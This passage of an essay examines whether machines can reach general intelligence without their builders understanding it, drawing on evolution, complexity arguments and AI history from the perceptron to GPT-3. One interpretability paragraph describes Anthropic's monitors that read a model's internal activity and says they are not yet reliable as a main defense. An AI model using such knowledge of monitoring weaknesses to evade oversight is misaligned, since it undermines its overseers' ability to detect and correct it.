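In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, summed up Darwin's theory as the principle that a "perfect and beautiful machine" can come about without a maker who knows how to build one. He meant this as a refutation, because he thought it absurd to put what he called Absolute Ignorance in the place of a wise creator.

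The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), accepts the summary and defends the principle. Animals vary, some variations help them survive and breed, and their offspring inherit those variations. Over many generations this can produce an eye or a brain, though no step requires anyone to know how either works.

Dennett compares this with Turing's discovery that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. In the 1930s a "computer" was usually a clerk who understood addition. Turing showed that a machine could do the clerk's work by following simple rules for changing symbols. This comparison is less useful against the argument, however, because it concerns the machine's ignorance, and the people who designed the first adding circuits understood addition.

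Selective breeding answers the objection that the argument was only about building things on purpose, which would exclude natural selection. Farmers bred sheepdogs by mating the dogs that worked best, long before anyone knew about genes, and nobody can yet fully explain how a sheepdog's brain produces herding. The farmers had a goal, a procedure and a test, and other farmers could repeat their success. They started with dogs, which were already intelligent, so breeding shows that people can build without understanding, but not that they can build from poor materials.

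### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists had a theory of such engines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. In 1824, Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser limit how much work an engine can get from heat, although he still held the mistaken belief that heat was a weightless fluid.

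In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, this is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into work. Without the theory, he could not have known how much room for improvement there was.

The steam engine shows that builders do not need a complete theory, but it differs from a neural network in two ways. Newcomen could explain what every part of his engine did, because seventeenth-century experiments had shown that air has weight and exerts pressure. Builders of neural networks cannot explain what most of the trained parameters do, although they know why each training step tends to lower the loss. Newcomen's customers could also judge an engine by how much water it raised per bushel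 of coal, whereas people still disagree about how to measure intelligence.

The parallel with flight has similar limits. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) approvingly quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's 1977 remark, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." But the Wright brothers tested many wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight, so they had measurements to guide them where theory failed.

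Despite these cases, builders still need a test that reliably favors what they want, which is a weaker requirement than understanding it. The test need not be defined in terms of intelligence. Natural selection favored whatever helped animals leave descendants, and intelligence spread where it helped them do so. Next-word prediction can likewise favor knowledge and reasoning, and checking whether a model predicted the right word requires no theory of intelligence.

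### Evolution as an existence proof

Human minds are evidence that a process without understanding can produce general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared them to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

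Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of getting from evolution to engineering. One is to repeat evolution's search on computers. The other is to infer that the problem cannot be extremely hard, since blind selection solved it, and to expect engineers to find their own solution. The second route needs an independent reason to trust engineers' ingenuity, because evolution is not evidence of their ability.

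Repeating the search would be extraordinarily expensive. Shulman and Bostrom start with about 10¹⁹ living insects and give each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. Allowing ten times as many for all animals together makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would therefore need to perform

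10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

operations per second. Depending on how detailed the simulation is, they put the figure between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Even their lowest figure comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year. That is some 600 billion times as many as the largest training runs so far, going by the estimate that Mohri and colleagues used in their study of data filtering.

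An engineer could avoid much of this work. Natural selection also had to produce digestion, immune systems and the chemistry of cells, while a computer runs on electricity. The extra food and slower growth that intelligence requires often outweigh its benefits to an animal, so selection favored it only some of the time. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing among these numbers.

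Gradient descent avoids much of the trial and error that evolution requires. Mutations are random, and selection acts only on their results. In a network with a billion parameters, finding the slope for each one by changing them separately would take about a billion runs. Gradient descent calculates all the slopes at once, using about as much computation as three runs. Language models also start with text by people whose intelligence had already evolved, so their builders do not have to repeat the search that produced that intelligence.

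Simply imitating evolution has been much less successful. In the late 1980s, Brooks helped found Artificial Life, a research community that tried, among other things, to evolve capable systems in simulations. He wrote in 2018 that it had not produced even the rudiments of general intelligence for very simple creatures.

### Would we see success however rare it was?

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection to the argument from evolution is that any civilization that asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet. This would be true whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

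Whether this makes our existence worthless as evidence depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is disputed. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Heads would certainly have put her in the first ten rooms, while tails would have given her a 1% chance of being there. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101, or about 99%.

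Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are more people. Before learning her room number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number favors heads by the same factor, so she then considers the two equally likely.

The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about evolution. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because many more observers like us would exist if it did. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many people like us exist would have to be completely certain that they do. With the self-sampling assumption alone, the mere fact that humans evolved does not indicate whether intelligence evolves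 easily, so one has to look at the details of how it happened.

Considerable intelligence evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed good memories and the use of tools, as crows and elephants did separately. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not explain octopus intelligence. This is evidence that evolving fairly clever animals from simple nervous systems is not extremely hard. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and evolution is known to have gone from a crow's level of intelligence to a human's only once.

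The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve, and that this would be a strange coincidence unless it normally takes far longer. In that case, it would hardly ever evolve before a planet became uninhabitable. But the same timing also limits the possible number of "hard steps", which are necessary developments that would each take longer on average than a planet stays habitable.

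The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. Among planets where n hard steps all succeed in time, the fraction where they finish that early is therefore

0.8ⁿ

With seven steps this is 21%, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With 100 steps it is about two in 10 billion. The evidence thus points to a small number of hard steps. It doesn't limit how hard each one was, because even a step that would normally take a trillion years has to happen quickly on any planet with someone to study it.

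Under this model, at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If the hard steps came earlier, in the origin of life or of complex cells, they would matter little to engineers, who need neither. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the argument from evolution. The argument has strong support under the self-indication assumption and mixed, perhaps moderate, support under the self-sampling assumption.

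The selection effect is also relevant only to how hard the problem is. Even if intelligence evolved on just one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, MacKenzie was still wrong, because a single mind that arose without a maker who understood how to make it is enough to refute him.

### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue that general intelligence in a machine is impossible, and compare it to perpetual motion. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behavior. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can model such systems well enough, because a complex system's behavior depends on its long history, not just its last state or two, and past averages are a poor guide to its future.

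Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as their standard of impossibility. It has been proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but they offer no such proof about brains. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out a large enough revolution. Rapaport answers that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

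Rapaport doubts that a machine needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. People have to act on partial models of the world because a complete one would overwhelm them. A balloonist who tried to track every atom in the balloon, for example, would never take off. Rapaport compares their whole argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

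Landgrebe and Smith's best argument that approximations must fail is that the errors grow exponentially. This is a serious problem for long forecasts. An error of 1 mm that doubles at every step exceeds a kilometer after 20 steps. But someone who looks where she is going and corrects the error back to 1 mm after each step is never more than 2 mm off. Acting successfully in a complex world often takes frequent correction and little long-range prediction.

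Their doubts about emulating brains have more support. Brooks cites *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. By 2018, scientists had mapped all the connections between them but still could not simulate how these produce much of the worm's behavior. If a complete wiring diagram isn't enough for a worm, copying a human brain with tens of billions of neurons will be very hard. But this difficulty affects only one route to general intelligence, and language models were built without copying a brain.

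Landgrebe and Smith also predicted in the book that it would be impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably can respond this way, although he denies that it understands what it is saying. Their theory was thus a poor guide to what training could achieve. *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024), another published response, proposes that the way forward is hybrid systems that evolve.

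### A proof that learning is intractable

A more precise argument comes from the theory of computation, in which a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. If a method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, that problem takes about 10³⁰, which would take a computer that performs a billion steps a second 40 trillion years.

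Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), say they have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a given length, such that

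Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of appropriate ones. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random behavior, and ε(n) is a margin that must not shrink too fast as situations get larger. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies to a question are appropriate, random replies succeed 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better.

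The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The problem involves a source of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and one has to determine which is true. One could use Dr. Ingenia's method to train a program on the source, then test it on new questions. If the program beat guessing, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if it didn't, no such program would exist. Since there should be no fast way to solve that problem, Dr. Ingenia's fast method should not exist either.

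Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. The mathematics does not change if one replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Learning to classify those photographs should then be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint is intractable.

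According to Guerzhoy, the error is that the source of data changes during the proof, from human behavior to any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that resemble nothing people do. Suppose a program scrambles each question with a secret key and answers with the last digit of the result. The program is short and its answers are perfectly regular, but if the scrambling is good, no feasible method can learn to predict them. So the proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every source, which Guerzhoy notes computer scientists have known in general terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behavior is one of the hard sources. Human behavior has a lot of structure; people's chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules.

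Van Rooij and colleagues' result does not bound the real difficulty in either direction. They call it a lower bound because Dr. Ingenia works in ideal conditions, and perfect data would make her task easier than a real engineer's. But her method must also work on every source, which makes her task harder.

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. They would need to define human-like behavior exactly and allow for inductive bias, since a learner whose bias suits human behavior could succeed where a blind search fails. They might also look for some part of human behavior that is provably unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages by hand with a secret list of random numbers, and no learner could predict the result without the list. But no human onlooker could either, so this failure would not make a machine less intelligent than a person. Guerzhoy claims only that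 the question of whether human-like intelligence is learnable remains open.

Van Rooij has since repeated the conclusion, telling Radboud University that AI systems can "never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and can at best be impressive decoys.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a dilemma based on evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then, since Earth produced such creatures, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or problems that computer scientists consider intractable are actually tractable. Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect could explain why we observe such an unlikely event, but one would still have to believe that it happened. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because intractability describes how the required computation grows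 with problem size, and evolution had to produce brains of only one size. For the same reason, even a repaired version of van Rooij and colleagues' proof would not by itself show that the human-sized problem is infeasible.

Results of this kind also count against the advice to understand intelligence first. De Haan, Wareham and van Rooij helped develop a formal model of how cognitive scientists infer mental processes from behavior. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), which summarizes theorems about such inferences, reports that the task is intractable even with complete and error-free data. If the explanation can be any length, no program can solve the task in every case. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (2023) that computational complexity might, under certain conditions, make it impossible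 to explain the mind in physical terms, even if the mind is entirely physical. These results also concern the hardest cases or special conditions, so scientists may still come to understand the mind. But anyone who takes worst-case theorems as a reason to give up on training a mind should be equally pessimistic about explaining one.

### What ignorance costs

People can build something that works without understanding it, but they find it harder to predict what it will do in new conditions. Olivia Guest, who worked with van Rooij on the proof, compares AI systems to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. A table based only on past records works well until someone builds a sea wall that changes the currents. A physical theory of the tides might still predict what happens next.

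Machine learning researchers also have trouble predicting whether a method will still work when conditions change. Wen and colleagues could not predict that one of the training methods that worked best on their small models would barely help a much larger model, and afterwards they could only guess why.

Models are also harder to diagnose than a faulty steam engine, which a mechanic could open and inspect. Researchers who studied why random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics could run the model as often as they liked, but they still came up with different explanations.

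Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers can read every parameter and record all the activity in a network, which nobody can do with a living human brain, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that his team was turning away from full explanation, which had proved difficult, toward safety work that could yield benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Computer scientists have proved that finding the part of a network responsible for a given behavior is intractable in the worst case, even with full access to the network.

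Partial understanding can still be useful. Li and colleagues could make a model less toxic by adjusting its internal activity, because they knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples. A flaw nobody suspects is much harder to find. A programmer who reads a short program that doubles numbers when it should square them will see the mistake at once. A neural network that has learned to double will pass a test with 2, and its builders may not discover the mistake until someone tests it with 3.

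## What the record since the 1950s shows

Researchers have built learning machines from minimal or flawed foundations since the 1950s, and critics have argued for just as long that the results would disappoint. Both sides made specific predictions, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

### The perceptron

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had a minimal foundation. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a retina of light sensors that are either on or off, a layer of association cells, and a few response cells that give the machine's answer. Each association cell receives signals from randomly chosen sensors and fires if the sum of those signals reaches a threshold. Training does not change this random wiring, only how strongly each association cell influences the answer.

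Random wiring is useful if similar pictures switch on similar sets of cells. If there are 1,000 association cells and every picture switches on 100 of them, two unrelated pictures share about 10 by chance. If two squares share 40 cells, while a square and a circle share only 5, strengthening the cells for one square helps the machine recognize the next square without making it misclassify circles as squares. The overlap has to be larger than chance within a class and smaller than chance between classes. Rosenblatt showed that this is enough for the machine to classify new pictures better than chance.

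*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt was more careful in his paper. He thought the perceptron could learn to name the color of a shape on the left, but would usually fail to name the object to the left of a square, because that depends on a relationship between two objects. Such tasks seemed to him to need a system "more advanced in principle".

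In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that no amount of training can overcome some limits of simple neural networks. Consider a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and fires if the sum reaches a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is greater than 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least t. Then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

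Adding a second layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, which a single layer cannot do. One inner unit fires if at least one input is on, and another fires if both are on. The output unit fires if the first inner unit is on and the second is off. The inner units are hard to train because the examples show only what the final answer should be.

Minsky and Papert considered networks with more layers and reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, points out that this was a guess added to a proof about single-layer networks. Rosenblatt had already written about networks with several layers and an early method for sending errors backward through them. But his funding ran out, and by 1970 only a few small groups were still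 working on neural networks.

The brothers blame a philosophical prejudice in favor of explicit symbols. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official story, in which the book proved that neural networks had to be abandoned, arose because the rival approach had established itself as the legitimate one. He says researchers rewrote that story when the networks came back in the late 1980s.

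Computers were also too slow. TD-Gammon, the backgammon network of the 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train, one participant estimates in a discussion of Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy*. The fastest computers of 1970 managed roughly 10 million operations a second, so the training would have occupied one of them for more than three weeks. The participant thinks affordable hardware from 1970 could have done it in a day, which is too optimistic.

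In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each inner connection contributed to the final error. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect on an on-off unit, leaving gradient descent with no slope to follow. Brooks later admitted that he and his colleagues had all dismissed backpropagation as a dead end.

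Researchers thus kept part of Rosenblatt's foundation and replaced the rest. Modern networks still add up weighted signals and start out random, but training changes every layer. Minsky and Papert correctly analyzed the original machine but misjudged its successors.

### The same kind of network on a million photographs

For another 25 years, critics could say that neural networks worked only on small problems. Most computer vision researchers wrote their own procedures for describing edges and corners, and used learning only for the last step, classifying those descriptions.

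HITB's *Google’s AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks* recounts how this changed in October 2012, when Hinton and two graduate students showed that a neural network could do far better. The students were Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The test was an annual competition based on ImageNet, in which a program made five guesses about what each photograph showed and failed if none was right. The Toronto network failed on 15.3% of the photographs, and the best competing entry failed on 26.2%. The Toronto network's 60 million parameters started out random, and it learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs in about six days on two graphics cards.

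ImageNet's makers collected its photographs with search engines, and estimated that only about one result in ten showed what they had searched for. They then paid people online to check the images and combined the votes. Even so, a 2021 audit estimated that about 6% of the labels in a standard ImageNet test set were wrong.

Researchers built on this foundation, and by 2015 deeper networks had cut the error rate below 4%. Brooks remarked in 2018 that the new networks had the same structure as those of the 1980s, but with about 12 layers instead of two or three. He credited their success to faster computers, a better function inside each unit, and a way of training in stages, although the 2012 network was not trained in stages. Hinton said that the way people were doing computer vision was "just wrong", even though it worked better than anything else.

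### Forecasts that failed and the Lighthill report

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others started from the opposite kind of foundation to the perceptron's. They wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and this approach beat the perceptron in the competition for funding. One of the programs, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic.

Dreyfus (1965) records in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would, within ten years, be the world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem. In October 1960, a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline, and the theorem took longer.

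Three other forecasts were bolder still, and all were wrong by decades. Mitchell reports that in 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. A few years later, Minsky said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved "within a generation".

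The British government commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field's first 25 years. In his report, published in 1973, he wrote that no part of the field had produced discoveries with "the major impact that was then promised". One general cause he gave was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that Ashby had already calculated for chess. A similarly negative report appeared in the United States, and both countries cut their funding sharply.

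Lighthill was right about the programs of his time, but combinatorial explosion was not a permanent barrier. Chess has far more continuations than AlphaZero could ever examine, so it learns which ones to examine. John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, told Lighthill in a 1973 debate that the real difficulty was that nobody had yet worked out how to describe the ordinary world formally, even in general terms. A reader quotes his remark under Brooks's essay.

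### Thirty million assertions entered by hand

Expert systems, which companies adopted in the early 1980s, avoided McCarthy's difficulty by covering only one subject each. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules, such as that a patient with a certain rash and a fever probably has measles. Mitchell says the results were brittle because the specialists also relied on common sense that nobody had put into the programs. If a clerk enters a patient's weight in the temperature field, a medical program may diagnose a fever of 70 °C because its rules don't include the fact that nobody can survive one.

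In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began writing out by hand the common sense that machines lacked, for reasons he explains in *CYC* (1995). They thought a machine could not learn from text without already knowing a great deal, because writers leave out whatever every reader knows. Textbooks do not mention that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Lenat planned to enter about a million such facts into the system, called Cyc, after which he expected it to know enough to learn the rest by reading.

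He gave examples of sentences that he thought required this knowledge:

- "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence."
- "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence."

Readers know that "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. They also know that a pen inside a box is for writing, while a pen with a box inside it is an enclosure. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions".

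By 1995 the Cyc team had entered about a million assertions in roughly 100 person-years of work, or about 40 per person per working day. Even carefully written assertions turned out to contain errors. For example, the rule that people can see each other's noses but not their hearts is wrong in the dark and during heart surgery. The team first put all the assertions into one pool, but eventually had to label them with the contexts in which they were true.

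Cyc never reached the stage of learning most things by reading. The blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes Liu's history of the project, which gives final totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cyc did have some specialized uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a request for patients with a certain infection after a certain operation. Cyc was meant to find those patients and show the steps in its reasoning.

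Lenat's team repaired Cyc's foundation but never replaced it. Cyc failed because nobody could write down knowledge fast enough or get the system to acquire the rest by itself. Careless inputs were not to blame, since its knowledge was better checked than that of almost any other AI system.

### Three hundred billion tokens from the web

In 2020 OpenAI tested the opposite approach with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It learned from about 300 billion tokens of text that nobody had checked for accuracy, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia.

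| | Cyc | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Assertions that staff wrote in a formal language | Text that people had written for other purposes |
| Amount | About 30 million assertions | About 300 billion tokens |
| Quality control | Staff wrote each assertion to be true in its context | Programs removed duplicates and pages that looked poor |
| What it does with a new question | Derives an answer from its assertions | Predicts which words would follow |
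| Whether people can trace an answer | Yes, step by step | No |

Sentences like Lenat's make up a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. GPT-3 replaces "they" with each possible meaning and compares how probable the rest of the sentence becomes. It chose correctly about 88% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Lenat was right about the simple word counts of 1995, but a large network's predictions are also statistics, and they resolved most sentences of the kind he thought statistics could not.

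Some of this success came from shortcuts. OpenAI found that about 45% of the test sentences also appeared in the training text, though GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the others. GPT-3 scored about 78%, compared with 94% for people, on WinoGrande, a larger test whose makers had filtered out sentences that simple word associations could solve. Later models scored higher. They were trained to predict text, as GPT-3 was, and then trained further.

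Cyc was well funded, since $200 million is a large budget even for training a language model. The bigger difference between Cyc and OpenAI's language models was in knowledge. Web text contained an enormous amount of knowledge that OpenAI did not have to pay anyone to write, most of it in a form that no Cyc engineer would have accepted. The text also contained common sense that it never stated directly. For example, no textbook says that people have to be awake to eat, but in millions of stories people wake up before they have breakfast. A network that predicts such stories well has to learn that pattern.

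The comparison is therefore strong evidence against one version of the poor-input objection, that a machine needs clean knowledge before it can learn from messy text. It doesn't show that errors are harmless, or that a person with a few thousand books could have built GPT-3. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that people can audit every step of Cyc's reasoning, an advantage over language models, which produce plausible answers that may be incorrect. They recommend combining the two, much as researchers now combine language models with proof checkers.

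### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from such cases that general methods that use ever cheaper computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge "by a large margin". He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search or learning.

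Sutton's examples include computer chess, where deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and Go, where the same thing happened 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, teams that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams that used statistical models and much more computation. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down its contents.

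The lesson is about how much knowledge a system starts with, so it supports building from minimal foundations more directly than building from flawed ones. The winning systems started with little knowledge, but many needed huge amounts of data.

Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved rather than disappeared. People choose the network's shape, training procedure, data set and labels. They also build an important fact into networks that label photographs, that an object stays the same object wherever it appears in the picture.

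Engineers build in the ability to recognize an object anywhere in a picture through convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position. A filter that covers a patch of 3 by 3 points needs nine weights. If a network had to learn a separate filter for each of the roughly 50,000 positions in a typical picture, it would need about 450,000 weights and would have to see an ear in every position to recognize ears everywhere. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this ability from data would be absurdly wasteful. He adds that networks also make errors because of what people leave out. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no driver would do, because people know that stop signs are red.

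Sutton accepts convolution, so the two disagree more about how to count the human contribution than about the facts. Later evidence partly supports both. In 2020 researchers at Google trained a network on images with almost none of convolution's built-in assumptions. It did worse than convolutional networks when both learned from about a million pictures, but better when both learned from 300 million. Built-in knowledge substituted for data and became less useful as data became plentiful, as Sutton would expect. But people still had to design the new network and collect the 300 million pictures.

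The human work also became much more reusable. An expert system's rules about measles are useless for chess, while one network design, the transformer, is now used for text, images and sound. The remaining task, as a reader of Brooks's post put it, is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

Brooks also objected to the cost of computation. Chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Large companies have since kept paying for more computation, so the expense has not stopped progress, but he was right that few others can afford it.

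Sutton chose his own cases, and they all support his view. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a more systematic study of 20 years of computer vision papers, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. But the study measured what researchers were doing, and they may have been following fashion. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) asks how far the lesson extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning. Chess has exact rules, and speech and photographs are abundant. For a rare disease with 200 known patients, a doctor's knowledge may still be worth building into a system.

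### Telling a tree from a ladder

A long series of successes in AI can still fail to lead to general intelligence. Mitchell quotes Stuart Dreyfus, who said that claims of progress in AI were like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". His brother Hubert called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that the early steps and the goal lie on one continuous path, so any improvement brings the goal closer.

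Engineers had built electronic dictionaries for machine translation by the mid-1950s, and many believed that good translation would come soon. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem. Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly because they were the easy ones, and that the few remaining ones were very hard.

Performance can rise steadily until a method reaches its limit, so a steady rise does not show whether the method can lead to general intelligence. Other kinds of evidence are more useful.

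Minsky and Papert's proof gave a reason to expect a limit at a particular level of ability, because it showed that no amount of training would let a single-layer network do certain things. Nobody has found a comparable proof that large networks with many layers cannot reach general intelligence.

Another test is whether the point of failure moves when the builders supply more of the same resources. Minsky and Papert wrote that perceptrons worked well on very simple problems but got worse very quickly as the tasks became harder. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern in arithmetic, adding two-digit numbers almost perfectly but getting only about one in ten five-digit sums right. If larger models had failed at the same point, that would have been a sign that more resources could not take the approach much further. They went much further, although some of the gain came from new kinds of training and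 from letting models write out their steps.

The range of tasks a system can do matters too. According to Chollet, people who built chess programs learned how to make a machine play chess, but neither that knowledge nor the programs could be applied to anything except similar board games. Those programs were not a step toward general intelligence. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. This is better evidence of progress toward general intelligence, but it would be stronger if none of the tasks resembled anything in the training text.

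Tests can also make machines seem more capable than they are. Mitchell warns that a test labelled "reading comprehension" may measure only a narrow part of that skill, and that machines can pass by using accidental patterns in the questions. Tests that remove such patterns, as WinoGrande was designed to do, are therefore more informative.

Hubert Dreyfus deserves credit for saying in advance what he thought digital computers could not do. In 1965 he divided intelligent activities into four areas. He thought computers could handle simple associations and simple formal problems, and would have limited success with complex formal problems such as chess and Go. He considered everyday, context-dependent activities completely out of reach, including translating natural languages, solving riddles and recognizing varied and distorted patterns. He argued that computers could work only with exact and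 unambiguous pieces of information, while people can leave a meaning vague until they need to make it precise.

Dreyfus's predictions about chess began to fail quickly. The New York Review of Books notes that a program called MacHack beat him. Papert also scorned his arguments. In the summary of *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert picks out the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 ping-pong matches against human players.

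Digital computers now also translate well and recognize distorted patterns, so Dreyfus was wrong to treat the limits of early programs as limits of the hardware. But he was largely right about his opponents' method of writing down exact rules, because nobody achieved these things that way. He quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A neural network does roughly that, and it runs on an ordinary digital computer because exact arithmetic can represent vague similarities as numbers.

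### How much the record proves

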